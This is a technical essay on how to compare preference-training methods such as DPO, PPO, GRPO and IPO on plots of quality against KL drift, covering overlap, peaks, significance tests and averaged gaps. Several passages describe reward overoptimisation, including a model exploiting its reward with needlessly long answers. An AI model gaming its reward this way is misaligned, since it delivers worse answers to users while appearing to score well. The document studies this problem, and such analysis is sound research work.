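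If so, the plot gives DAR a large advantage. A single batch usually moves a model only a little, so the second part of the penalty should be small. Suppose a DAR model is 20 nats from the reference policy and 0.1 nats from the current one. It would appear at 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 2.09 nats, while a GRPO model with the same drift from the reference policy would appear at 20.

"Interpolated" might instead refer to the divergence from a single blend of the two policies, since He and colleagues prove that the two penalties act like one penalty for moving away from such a blend. DAR would then be at 2.09 nats or less. With α at zero, neither measure would depend on the reference policy at all, so a DAR model could be any distance from it and still appear near the left edge of the plot.

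Some evidence suggests that a low α lets the model drift further. When He and colleagues lowered α, performance rose and the answers became longer. At α = 0, the model exploited the reward with needlessly long answers, and 8% of its responses had no end marker.

If the curves were plotted against ordinary drift, DAR might still be ahead everywhere, its curve might cross the others, or it might lie so far to the right that the shared range is small. The published plot doesn't show which of these is true, so it doesn't establish that DAR dominates at equal drift from the reference policy.

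Results that don't use the horizontal axis are unaffected. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, DAR's best checkpoints beat the reference policy's answers 92.4% of the time on average across the three tasks, against 85.2% for GRPO. He et al. also added the two penalties to PPO and reported a better trade-off than with standard PPO. One of those versions set α to 0.9, where the interpolated measure is much closer to ordinary drift, so the axis is less likely to explain that improvement. For DAR, anyone with the saved models could settle the question without further training by measuring every method's drift from the reference policy and redrawing the plot.

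## What does the shared range establish by itself?

Suppose researchers have measured both methods' drift in the same way, and the curves still share only part of their range. In case 3 of the invented figures, method A is ahead at both 4 and 8 nats. If the curves don't cross between those runs, A dominates B from 4 to 8 nats.

This is enough for a developer whose drift limit lies in that range. A developer with a limit of 8 nats might use less, because quality may peak earlier. But A does at least as well as B at the drift where B does best, so A's best result within the limit is at least as good as B's. This holds for curves of any shape. The only case it doesn't cover is if B does best below 4 nats, where B has no runs.

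A's lead in the shared range doesn't establish that A would also lead at 16 nats, where only B has a run. Although A won every direct comparison, a developer who accepts that much drift has good reason to pick B, because B's score of 0.75 there is higher than A's best score of 0.60. More runs between 4 and 8 nats won't settle how A would do at 16.

### Comparing peaks

Developers who can stop training wherever true quality is best need to compare the methods' peak quality instead. That comparison requires runs that go past each peak, but not a shared range, because two methods may peak at very different drifts.

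Suppose quality rises to a single peak as drift increases, then falls. If a method's last runs are clearly worse than an earlier one, further drift will only lower quality, and the peak lies between the runs on either side of the best one. If the last run is the best, the peak may lie further on, and the best score is only a lower bound on the peak quality.

If A's curve has turned down and B has a run above A's peak, B has the higher peak, even if B's curve is still rising. If B's best run is below A's peak, we can conclude that A has the higher peak only if B's curve has also turned down. If A's curve is still rising, we can't conclude that B has the higher peak, however well B scores.

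In case 3 both methods are still rising at their last runs, so neither peak is known. The peaks are also unknown in case 4, where A is still rising at its last run. B falls from 0.70 at 16 nats to 0.55 at 32, but its first run is its best, so it may have peaked before 16 nats at a score above 0.70. Similarly, the best score of Rafailov and colleagues' largest IPO model is only a lower bound on its peak, because the model barely overoptimised.

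### A bounded method that finishes first

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three methods in a model with five possible outputs, small enough to calculate exactly.

| Output | Reference probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

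The best output is c, but the proxy scores d and e higher, and the reference policy rarely produces them. The reference policy's average true reward is 0.31.

The flexible method stands in for training a model's weights. It multiplies each output's probability by e^(λ × proxy reward), rescales the results to add up to 1, and raises λ from 0 to 20. The selection method is best-of-n with n up to 4,096. The bounded method stands in for rewriting a prompt. It multiplies the probabilities by e^(t × f), where f is a fixed number for each output (−1, 0, 1, 1.5 and 2, in order) and t is at most 2.

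At the end of their curves, the bounded method has a true reward of 0.603, the flexible method 0.398 and selection about 0.100. A reader who saw only the final models would pick the bounded method, even though selection had peaked at 0.680 and the flexible method at 0.666 earlier on their curves.

Wahi doesn't report the drift at these points, but the model is fully specified, so we can calculate it.

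| Drift | Selection | Flexible | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 nats | 0.477 | 0.472 | 0.462 |
| 0.57 nats | 0.624 | 0.610 | 0.577 |
| 1.00 nats | 0.678 | 0.662 | 0.607 |
| 1.21 nats | 0.678 | 0.666 | 0.604 |
| End of the curve | 0.100 (5.30 nats) | 0.398 (2.66 nats) | 0.603 (1.22 nats) |

The bounded method scores lowest at every drift level in the table. It also has the lowest peak, about 0.607 near 1 nat. All three methods peak within the shared range of 0 to 1.22 nats, so we can compare the peaks directly. They come in the same order as the scores at equal drift. The order reverses only at the endpoints, because the bounded method stops soon after its peak while the others go far past theirs. If the limit on t were 4 instead of 2, the bounded method would also end at 0.398.

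Peaks and equal-drift scores don't always agree. They didn't in Gao and colleagues' comparison of best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning.

The proxy reward would have been little help in choosing among Wahi's three methods. At 1 nat, their proxy rewards are within 0.005 of one another, while their true rewards differ by up to 0.07.

The bounded method isn't safe in general either. Wahi also tries a proxy that overrates output a, which the reference policy already produces half the time. The reference policy is then the best policy. All three methods get worse from the start, and the bounded one falls to a true reward of about 0.04.

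A small change to the model also shows how the single-hump assumption can fail. Suppose output e, which the proxy scores highest, really is the best answer, with a true reward of 1 instead of 0.1. The true reward from best-of-n then rises to 0.72 with 10 samples, falls to 0.60 at around 50 as the method picks the mediocre output d more often, and climbs towards 1 as larger samples almost always include e. Someone who stopped at 50 samples would see a clear peak and fall, and would underestimate the best the method could do. Wahi cites work on sampling methods that also allows for quality to fall first and improve later.

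Assuming a single hump therefore means making an assumption about the reward model's mistakes. This is reasonable when the highest-scoring outputs are mostly exploits, but risky when some of them may be excellent answers that the reference policy rarely gives.

### From separate runs to a difference curve

Unlike Wahi's exact curves, real ones consist of scattered runs. Two methods rarely have runs at exactly the same drift, so researchers have to estimate quality between runs. Within the shared range, runs on both sides constrain each estimate.

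Video engineers have tested how well this works. They compare codecs, which are methods of compressing video, by plotting picture quality against bitrate, the amount of data used per second. In *Beyond Bjøntegaard*, Herglotz, Kränzler and colleagues (2022) compressed six videos with two codecs at 16 settings, then drew curves through only four of the settings and checked them against all 16. With the usual measure of picture quality, curves drawn by Akima interpolation missed the true bitrate by an average of 0.37%, and those drawn by cubic spline interpolation missed it by 0.63%.

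When the quality measure levels off near its maximum, the spline's average error rose to 9.1% and its largest error to 110%, because the curve swung far from the data points. Akima's errors were 1.1% and 7.4%. Reward curves often level off too, so a smooth spline is a poor choice for them. Straight lines are cruder, but they can't create a peak higher than any run reached.

Training results also change with the random seed. A researcher can train each method with several seeds and estimate each seed's quality at a fixed set of drift levels, using only that seed's checkpoints. Subtracting B's average from A's at each level gives a difference curve, and the variation between seeds can be used to compute a confidence interval for it. The curve should cover only the drift levels that every seed reached. Beyond those levels, the average includes only the seeds that drifted furthest, which may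 not be typical.

In case 3, the difference is 0.10 at 4 nats and 0.05 at 8. Suppose these are averages over five seeds per method, and that scores at each level have a standard deviation of 0.05 between seeds. The standard error of the difference is 0.05 × √(2/5), or about 0.032. The 95% interval is 0.03 to 0.17 at 4 nats and −0.02 to 0.12 at 8. A is convincingly ahead at 4 nats, but its lead at 8 could be chance. With ten seeds per method and the same averages, A's lead would be significant at 8 nats as well.

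Extra checkpoints don't replace extra seeds. A lucky seed can raise a whole curve, so twenty checkpoints from one run may all make the method look better than it is.

The same noise makes it hard to tell whether a curve has turned down. The bounded method's true reward falls by only 0.004 after its peak, so with this much variation between seeds, the curve would look like a plateau.

### "Better everywhere" and "better somewhere"

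Suppose a researcher compares two methods at ten drift levels and tests each difference at the 5% significance level. Whether the researcher needs a stricter threshold because there are ten tests depends on the claim.

The researcher can claim that A is better at every level only if all ten tests pass, and no correction is needed. If the claim is false, there is at least one level where A isn't better. The test at that level has at most a 5% chance of passing by mistake, and the claim can't be made unless it passes. So the chance of a false claim is at most 5%, however many levels there are.

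To claim that A is better at some level, the researcher needs only one test to pass, so each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. If the methods are equally good and the researcher runs ten independent tests at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Requiring each test to pass at the 0.5% level brings this below 5%. Tests on checkpoints from the same runs aren't independent, so the uncorrected rate would usually be lower than 40%, but it could still be well above 5%.

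The claim that method A is better at every level in the shared range is hard to establish even when it's true. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting A's advantage, ten independent tests will all detect it only 11% of the time. A test that fails to detect it is therefore weak evidence that the curves cross.

Economists use the same kind of test to compare distributions of income. One distribution dominates another if, at every income level, the share of people below that level is no larger in the first than in the second. Davidson and Duclos (2008), in *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance*, point out that most earlier tests took dominance as the null hypothesis. When such a test fails to reject dominance, dominance may be real, or the sample may be too small. Davidson and Duclos instead take non-dominance as the null hypothesis and try to reject it. One of their tests divides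 the gap at each income level by its standard error and uses only the smallest result. In a large sample, the test rejects non-dominance at the 5% level if that result exceeds about 1.64.

They also show that, for continuous distributions, dominance can be established only over a restricted range that leaves out the extremes. At the very bottom, neither distribution has anyone below the line, so the two are always tied. At the lowest income in the sample, the test result is only slightly above 1, however large the sample is.

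At zero drift, every method is still the reference policy, so the trade-off curves all start at the same score. Close to zero, the gap between them is too small to detect. A claim that method A is better "at every level of drift" therefore needs a starting point above zero, which the researcher should state.

That starting point can come from the data. Davidson and Duclos fix the upper end of the range and extend the lower end as far as the test still passes. For drift, a researcher could choose 8 nats in advance, work down through 7, 6 and 5, and stop at the first level where the test fails. The error rate stays at 5%, because the claim can include a level where A isn't better only if the test at that level passes by mistake. If the researcher instead searches the whole plot for any stretch where A is better, the claim is that A is better somewhere, and it needs the correction.

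Running more seeds usually lengthens the range found this way, so a short range may only mean that there were few runs. The range also may not match the one a developer cares about.

Tests at ten levels also leave the gaps between them unchecked. If the difference changes smoothly and A leads by a wide margin at two neighbouring levels, a reversal between them is unlikely. If the margin is small, a new run between those levels would be more useful than repeating an old one.

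### One number for the whole range

Researchers often want to sum up two curves in a single number. Video coding has had a standard way to do this since 2001, when Gisle Bjøntegaard proposed what engineers now call the Bjøntegaard delta. It is the average gap between two curves over their shared range. The usual version compares bitrates at equal picture quality:

Δ = 10^M − 1

M = 1/(Q₂ − Q₁) · ∫ [ log₁₀ R_A(Q) − log₁₀ R_B(Q) ] dQ, from Q₁ to Q₂

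R_A(Q) and R_B(Q) are the bitrates that codecs A and B need to reach quality Q. Q₁ is the higher of the two curves' lowest qualities, and Q₂ is the lower of their highest qualities, so the integral covers exactly the shared range. The logarithm stops high bitrates from dominating the average. A result of −0.10 means that A needs about 10% less data than B for the same quality.

*Working practices using objective metrics for evaluation of video coding efficiency experiments* (2020), a guide from ITU-T, the United Nations' telecommunication standards body, gives this example of an older and a newer codec. Quality is in decibels, and higher is better.

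| Setting | Older: kbit/s | Older: quality | Newer: kbit/s | Newer: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 29,420 | 40.19 | 28,020 | 40.38 |
| 27 | 8,876 | 39.44 | 7,623 | 39.70 |
| 32 | 4,565 | 38.42 | 3,662 | 38.86 |
| 37 | 2,551 | 36.90 | 1,979 | 37.54 |

The shared range runs from 37.54 to 40.19 decibels. Over that range, linear interpolation between the points gives the newer codec a data saving of about 37%. Comparing the codecs at equal settings would give savings of only 5% to 22%, because the newer codec also delivers better quality at each setting. Comparing training methods at equal β can mislead in the same way.

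*The Bjøntegaard Bible* (Herglotz, Och and colleagues, 2023) compares the result calculated from a few settings with the result calculated from every setting in the range. In tests of single codec features, switched on and off, the average error was 0.47 percentage points with two settings, 0.08 with four and 0.04 with six. The errors were much larger in less standard uses, at 5.4 percentage points for one measure of three-dimensional point clouds and 8.6 for a comparison of quality against encoding energy.

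The usual version doesn't suit reward curves that turn down. It needs a single cost for each level of quality, and a curve with a hump reaches the same quality twice, once on the way up and once on the way down. The alternative is to average the quality gap at equal drift:

average gap = 1/(k₂ − k₁) · ∫ [ A(k) − B(k) ] dk, from k₁ to k₂

where k₁ and k₂ are the ends of the shared drift range. Herglotz and colleagues advise against this version for video, because two codecs' costs may not overlap at all. For reward curves it may be the only one available, and its result also depends on how the drift axis is scaled.

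Either version can hide a crossing. In case 2, A leads by 0.15 at 2 nats and by 0.05 at 4, and B leads at 8. Suppose B scored 0.75 at 8 nats instead of 0.70, giving it a lead of 0.15 there. With straight lines between the runs, A leads by an average of 0.10 from 2 to 4 nats, which contributes 0.10 × 2 = 0.20 to the integral. B leads by an average of 0.05 from 4 to 8 nats, which contributes −0.05 × 4 = −0.20. The average gap is therefore zero, although the choice of method changes the score by 0.15 at each end of the range.

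Herglotz and colleagues give a real example, which they say they picked to make the point. Turning on one codec feature lowered the bitrate of a test video by an average of 0.08%, but the curves crossed at about 39 decibels, with a saving on one side and a loss on the other. An average that small is also no bigger than the method's typical error. In another example the curves didn't cross, but the difference ranged from about 5% to 20%, with an average of 14%. They recommend plotting the difference curve along with the average.

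### How much overlap is enough?

When two curves barely overlap, the average covers only a narrow range and may depend on very few runs. The ITU-T guide describes leaving out the parts where only one curve has data, because extending the other curve can give unpredictable results. Any such fitted extension needs separate justification. The guide also describes calculating the average with two kinds of interpolation and treating it as more reliable when the two results are close.

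Herglotz and colleagues compared a conventional codec with one based on neural networks, and found only one of the conventional codec's four points in the shared range. The estimated difference was −49%, but about −43% when they used all the available settings. To catch such cases, they recommend checking an overlap ratio, which is the length of the shared range divided by the length of the range that at least one curve covers. They credit a 2009 standards proposal with an earlier reliability measure based on overlap.

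The codecs in the ITU-T example have an overlap ratio of 2.65/3.48, or 0.76. Cases 1 and 2 of the invented figures have a ratio of 1. In case 3 the shared range is 4 nats long and the runs cover 14 nats in all, so the ratio is 0.29. In case 4 the ratio is zero, so there is no average to calculate.

The finding that A leads from 4 to 8 nats in case 3 holds even if the ratio is low, but the average over those 4 nats shouldn't then be used to judge the whole plot. The estimate can still be poor when the ratio is high, since the shared range may contain few runs or the curves may cross inside it. So a researcher who reports an average should also give the ends of the shared range and the number of runs each method has inside it.

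An image-compression result shows why the number of runs matters. *Source-Anchored Visual Autoregression for Extreme Image Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports, as a supplementary summary, a Bjøntegaard delta of −91.41% for its codec against an older one, MS-ILLM. The new codec has two points, with distortion scores of 0.187 and 0.219, where lower is better. MS-ILLM has five points, from 0.094 to 0.339, so the overlap ratio is about 0.13. None of the five lies between 0.187 and 0.219, so every MS-ILLM value in the average is interpolated between its points at 0.151 and 0.287.

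Wang and colleagues used a cubic curve for this. Straight lines on the same logarithmic scale give a data saving of 88% instead of 91%. The new codec's advantage doesn't depend on either curve. MS-ILLM uses 0.0113 bits per pixel at a distortion of 0.287, which is worse than any distortion in the shared range, while the new codec never uses more than 0.0043. As long as MS-ILLM needs more data for better images, the new codec therefore saves at least 62% throughout the shared range.

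## What have comparisons of online and offline methods shown, and over what range?

The 2023 claim that DPO dominates PPO came from a small, controlled experiment. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large on film reviews, then trained it to continue the opening of a review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward and labelled the preference pairs. DPO used those pairs directly, PPO used a reward model fitted to them, and a version called PPO-GT used the classifier's score.

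The experiment used four penalty strengths for DPO, from 0.05 to 5, and four drift targets for PPO, at 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats. A PPO run can end above or below its target, but most of the points should lie at or below about 12 nats. The experiment is therefore evidence about fairly low drift and gives no support for the claim at 30 or 50 nats.

DPO also beat PPO-GT, which no method could have done at equal drift if PPO-GT had been optimised perfectly. PPO-GT trains a policy to maximise true reward minus β times drift. The policy that maximises this objective has the highest true reward available at its own level of drift, because any policy with more reward at the same drift would score higher. DPO's lead therefore shows that the PPO runs fell short of their optimum, even though Rafailov and colleagues had tuned one of their two PPO-GT implementations. This is good evidence that PPO was hard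 to run well, but it doesn't show whether sampling during training helps.

The paper's other comparisons do not plot results against drift. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. The late checkpoints of one DPO run were slightly worse than the earlier ones, and Rafailov and colleagues asked whether this was overoptimisation.

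### The same loss, online and offline

DPO and PPO differ in both the loss and the source of the responses. Tang and colleagues compared an offline and an online method that differ only in the source, since both minimise the IPO loss. In the online method, the model generates two responses to each prompt and a proxy preference model chooses the preferred one.

The proxy reward model was trained on the same dataset that the offline method used. In most reinforcement learning, an online learner has the advantage of receiving the true reward. Here it received only the proxy's estimates, so it wasn't certain to outperform the offline method.

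The policies and proxies had 770 million parameters each, and the four datasets covered Reddit summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chat Arena, where users compare two chatbots' answers side by side. Each win rate came from 2,048 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points for win rates near 50%. A difference between two checkpoints therefore has to be about 3 points before it is unlikely to be due to chance. Each drift estimate used one sampled response per prompt and summed the exact divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities at every step.

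The two methods had very different sweeps.

| Setting | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000003, 0.00001 or 0.00003 |
| Penalty β | 0.1 | 0.1, 0.5 or 1 |
| Training steps | 4,000 | 4,000 or 20,000 |

Pooling up to 18 combinations raises the upper edge of the offline points, which gives offline methods the advantage mentioned earlier. But it puts them at a disadvantage if we compare the middles of the two clouds, because the poor offline settings lower the middle of their cloud and the plot shows no poor online settings.

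The single online setting also benefited from some tuning, because it came partly from earlier work that had tuned extensively on the summarisation dataset. Tang and colleagues didn't tune it for the other three datasets. The online method's lead at the peak was largest on summarisation and helpfulness. The helpfulness result is the cleaner evidence, since only the offline method benefited from a search on that dataset.

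The fixed opponent might also bias the results. Tang and colleagues trained it online, using the gold model instead of the proxy. If online training produces a recognisable style, the online policies would share it with their opponent, which could change their win rates, though it's hard to say by how much or in which direction. Scoring the same policies against a second opponent, such as the reference policy, would be a simple check.

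### Was it a Pareto improvement?

In their introduction, Tang and colleagues call online algorithms "a pareto improvement over offline algorithms", which strictly means that online algorithms dominate at every level of drift. When they describe the plots, they say more cautiously that online is "generally" better at a fixed level of drift. This allows for exceptions, and a single real exception would disprove the stronger claim.

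The stronger claim also applies only to the range the two methods share. The text gives no figures for where either method's runs begin or end on any of the four datasets, so readers have to judge that range from the plots. The offline sweep was meant to spread the runs over more drift, and some levels of drift may well have offline points but no online ones.

The claim that online training reaches the higher peak is better supported, because both methods' curves turn down within the observed runs. However, Tang and colleagues report a statistically significant gap only for the four datasets combined, and they don't describe the test. A developer who can stop training at the peak has good reason to prefer the online method for summarisation and helpfulness, and a weaker reason for Chat Arena and harmlessness, where its lead was smaller.

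### Coverage or sampling order?

An online method trains on many more responses than a fixed dataset contains. It also trains on them in a particular order, because each pair comes from the current version of the model. To find out which difference matters, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and used them as an offline dataset.

Training on the pairs in their original order repeats the online run. Training statistics from the two runs stayed within about 0.1% of each other for most of the run, but only once the data matched token for token. Losing one or two batches made the learning curves diverge, which gives some idea of how much a single run depends on chance.

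They then shuffled the pairs. The shuffled dataset has the same prompts, responses and labels as the online run, so if coverage explained the gap, training on it should have matched the online method. Training on the shuffled data mostly did little better than ordinary offline training, except on Chat Arena, where it came much closer to the online result.

Poor data quality doesn't explain the gap either. When Tang and colleagues built a dataset entirely from the final online policy's responses, which were much better than the original ones, offline training improved only slightly on the reference policy. Datasets in which at least one response in each pair came from the reference policy worked better. Offline training seems to need responses close to those the model already produces. The original dataset had that advantage because the researchers had fine-tuned the reference policy on the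 responses in all four datasets, both preferred and rejected.

These results depend on the loss. IPO is contrastive, so it raises the winner relative to the loser. Tang and colleagues also tried a loss that ignores the loser and trains the model to imitate the winner. With this loss, the shuffled data matched the online method over the drift those runs reached, so coverage was a good explanation here. On Chat Arena, ordinary offline training did slightly better than online training at high drift. Online sampling therefore isn't a Pareto improvement for every loss, even within these experiments.

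The gap between online and offline methods narrowed slowly as policies grew larger. Tang and colleagues trained policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters against the same proxy and compared the methods' best results at each size, taking the 90th percentile over all of a method's runs as its best result. At 3 billion parameters, the two methods performed about equally on Chat Arena. Each size starts from its own reference policy, so a budget of 10 nats isn't equivalent across sizes.

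### How fresh does the data have to be?

Tang and colleagues also varied how thoroughly they shuffled. A little shuffling left the trade-off curve unchanged, but heavier shuffling lowered it. So the responses can be somewhat out of date without lowering the curve much.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used one copy of a model to generate responses and trained a second copy on them. They replaced the first copy with the latest version of the second every s updates. Training is fully online when s is 1 and offline when the first copy is never replaced. They call anything in between semi-online.

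The starting model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For maths problems, a program checked each answer, and DPO trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. For chat prompts, an 8-billion-parameter reward model chose the best and worst responses. The table gives accuracy on Math500, a set of competition problems, and the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark on which GPT-4o judged the responses. Each column comes from a separate set of training runs.

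| Training | Updates between refreshes | Math500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 58.5% |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 62.8% |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 59.1% |

On maths, the online and semi-online results are nearly indistinguishable given standard errors of between 1 and 2 points, and all of them beat offline DPO. On chat prompts, refreshing every ten updates recovered most of the online advantage. Refreshing every hundred updates was too unstable on these prompts with the settings Lanchantin and colleagues used, perhaps because the model went through all 1,000 prompts in the dataset in 32 updates.

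These results compare selected checkpoints without matching them for drift. For chat, the researchers kept the checkpoint with the highest reward on held-out prompts, after adjusting for length, so the result roughly compares each method's peak. It is useful to a developer who wants the best score and can accept whatever drift comes with it.

The online models may have moved a long way from their starting point. Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference policy fixed in some DPO runs, and in others updated it along with the copy of the model that generated responses. Updating the reference made online training on maths more stable, as runs with a fixed reference were more likely to collapse into very short answers. But it also loosened the limit on total drift, because a moving reference keeps each stage of training close to the previous one, not to the starting model.

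Online DPO on chat prompts alone also lowered accuracy on Math500, from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and math prompts together gave 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval, so a developer can avoid the loss if they know which skill to protect and have data for it. But there are no matching figures for offline DPO after chat training. It may have lost less, so a developer who cares mainly about older skills can't tell from these results which method to choose.

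### Repairing the offline penalty

Semi-online training still needs new responses. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, tried to get some of the same benefit from the fixed dataset alone. They start from the weakness described earlier, that the offline penalty resembles the true KL penalty only while the model writes responses like those in the dataset.

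Their correction multiplies the loss on each pair by a weight:

weight = [ p(w) / q(w) ] · [ p(l) / q(l) ]

where p is the model in training, q the reference policy, w the winner and l the loser. Pairs that the current model would still write count for more, and pairs it has moved away from count for less. If the model now gives the winner half its original probability and the loser a tenth, the weight is 0.05, and the pair hardly affects training. Very large weights would make training erratic, so the researchers cap them.

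In theory, this correction makes an average over the fixed dataset equal to an average over the model's own responses, if both models can produce the same set of responses. A real dataset holds only a few responses per prompt, so the correction can't account for text missing from the dataset, though it does limit how far the model moves toward such text. Offline training often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, which shrinks the correction's weights, and training gradually stops.

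Nguyen and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a gold reward model and two passes through the data. With β at 0.01, DPO and most of its variants peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then got worse. The corrected version settled at a square-root KL of about 5.5, or a KL of roughly 30 nats, and its performance didn't decline. The other methods reached higher KL, so the plot beyond that point includes only methods that were already overoptimising.

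The correction doesn't always reduce drift. With β at 0.1, the corrected model drifted further than the others and had a higher win rate. A moderate cap gave the highest win rate, about 92%, and the most drift. The end of this method's curve therefore depends on both β and the cap, and a sweep over β alone would cover only part of its range.

The baselines were all offline: DPO, DPO with an extra term for imitating good answers, DPO with a length penalty, and χPO, which uses a stronger penalty. χPO also avoided the decline at low β. The experiment therefore shows that an offline method can be changed to improve more for the same amount of drift, up to about 30 nats on this task. It didn't include an online curve, so it can't show how much of the gap Tang and colleagues found would be closed by the correction.

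### When should each approach win?

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, theoretically compare DPO with fitting a reward model and then optimising a policy against it, which they call RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They score each final policy by V, the usual objective of reward minus β times drift, but with the true reward in place of the proxy.

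The result depends on whether the reward model can express the true reward and whether the policy can express the ideal behaviour. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, these two conditions give four cases.

| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy express the ideal behaviour? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO tie |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better |
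| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Either can win |

When the reward model and the policy are both too limited, in exactly the same way, RLHF and offline DPO tie, and online DPO can beat both. But Shi and colleagues construct a case where only the policy is too limited and online DPO can't match RLHF.

All of this holds at a fixed β, but runs with the same β can end at different drifts. In case 1 of the invented figures, method A is ahead at every measured drift, yet it can still end with a lower V than B. If β is 0.1 and A's run ends at 8 nats, its V is 0.60 − 0.80, or −0.20. If B's run ends at 4 nats, its V is 0.35 − 0.40, or −0.05. B's V is higher because B drifted less.

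In the second row of the table, however, the result carries over to equal drift. RLHF finds the policy with the highest V among those the model can express, and no other policy in that set has more true reward at the same drift, by the argument about PPO-GT. If this holds at every β, RLHF matches or beats DPO at every drift level that RLHF's sweep reaches. In the third row, the same guarantee holds for DPO. In the last row, neither method has a guarantee, and this case is probably the most realistic for a small model and an imperfect reward model.

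The results also change when data is limited. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the true reward depends on only k of d features. A reward model can exploit this sparsity, while DPO has to learn a more complicated function that combines the reward with the reference policy's behavior. With n samples, the reward model's error shrinks at least as fast as √(k·log d / n), up to minor factors, while DPO's error is at least of order d/n.

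With 1,000 features, of which 10 matter, and 5,000 samples, these expressions give about 0.12 for the reward model and 0.20 for DPO, ignoring constants. With 50,000 samples they give 0.04 and 0.02, so the first bound no longer guarantees an advantage for the reward model. A slower estimation method restores the advantage, because its error is of order k·log d / n, or about 0.001 with 50,000 samples. The benefit of a separate reward model therefore depends on the amount of data and on how well researchers fit the model.

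Shi and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2-large agree with much of this. The experiments used 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, and as data became scarce, a separate reward model learned the preferences better than DPO did. The results fit the theory less well when both models were inadequate, which Shi and colleagues attribute to a reward model that was too weak.

Tang and colleagues' results only partly fit the theory. Their proxy models judged new responses more accurately than the offline policies did, as expected if reward models learn more from the same data. But the offline policies were also more accurate than the online ones, picking the winner in 60% to 70% of the original preference pairs, compared with under 50% for the online policies. The online policies still wrote better answers. Since judging responses more accurately didn't lead to writing better ones, a more accurate reward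 model can't be the whole reason for the online method's lead.

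## What does it mean when the curves cross?

Models trained with DPO tend to write longer and longer answers, because preference datasets often favour length and DPO amplifies the bias. One remedy is length regularisation, which adds a correction for length to the training objective. In a 2024 study of overoptimisation, Rafailov and colleagues compared it with standard DPO on the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The regularised model did worse in what they call the "lower KL constraint region", so which method does better seems to depend on how far the model has drifted from its starting point.

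The phrase could mean low drift, in which case length regularisation starts slowly and may catch up later. But elsewhere in the paper, a lower KL constraint is a looser one, which lets the model drift further. If the phrase has that meaning here, the regularised model falls behind at high drift, which would fit the paper's remark that the length correction might make overoptimisation worse. The paper doesn't report the drift at which the order changes, or whether the regularised model does better at other levels of drift.

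The ranking of the methods also depends on how quality is measured. The regularised model had the higher win rates once they were adjusted for length, so a developer who thinks the judge overrates long answers might prefer it anyway.

Each win rate came from 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points near 50%. If the two models' results were independent, their win rates would have to differ by almost 9 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Showing that two curves cross requires two such differences, in opposite directions.

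### Noise, tuning or a real difference

The curves of two equally good methods will usually appear to cross. If a researcher measures both methods at five drift levels with independent errors, each is equally likely to be ahead at each level. The chance that the same one leads at all five is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 16, so the measured curves cross at least once about 94% of the time.

The comparison between PPO and the new algorithm in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* shows how hard noise can be to rule out. The gaps between the two methods were small, and each method's reward moved up and down as drift increased, which suggests a lot of variation between runs. Limited resources kept the researchers from running many repeats. When GPT-4o mini judged the answers instead, it preferred the new algorithm at every penalty strength tested. But that test used only 32 prompts per dataset, with each pair of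 answers shown in both orders, and it compared the methods at equal penalty, not at equal drift. The methods may still differ in a way that the reward curves don't show.

To establish a crossing, a researcher can pick one low and one high drift level in advance, then test whether one method leads at the low level and the other leads at the high level. Suppose the scores in case 2 of the invented figures are averages over five seeds, with the same standard deviation of 0.05 as before. A's lead at 2 nats is 0.15, with a 95% interval of 0.08 to 0.22. B's lead at 8 nats is 0.10, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.17. Both leads are significant, so the curves cross. The researcher doesn't need to correct for multiple tests, because both tests have to pass to establish a crossing.

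Finding where the curves cross is harder. Linear interpolation between the runs puts the crossing point at 5.3 nats, but A's lead at 4 nats is only 0.05, with an interval of −0.02 to 0.12, so the curves could cross on either side of 4 nats. New seeds at 4 and 6 nats would locate the crossing more precisely than more seeds at the ends of the curves.

Uneven tuning can also produce a crossing that running more seeds won't remove. Suppose two methods respond identically to the learning rate. With a low rate, both score 0.50 at 4 nats and 0.55 at 16. With a high rate, both score 0.40 at 4 nats and 0.65 at 16. If a researcher runs method A only at the low rate and method B only at the high rate, A leads at 4 nats and B leads at 16. Running each method at both rates would make the two envelopes identical. A milder form of this problem can arise whenever a new method uses settings tuned for another.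 *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* used default settings that had been optimised for PPO, and says further tuning was expected to help its own algorithm.

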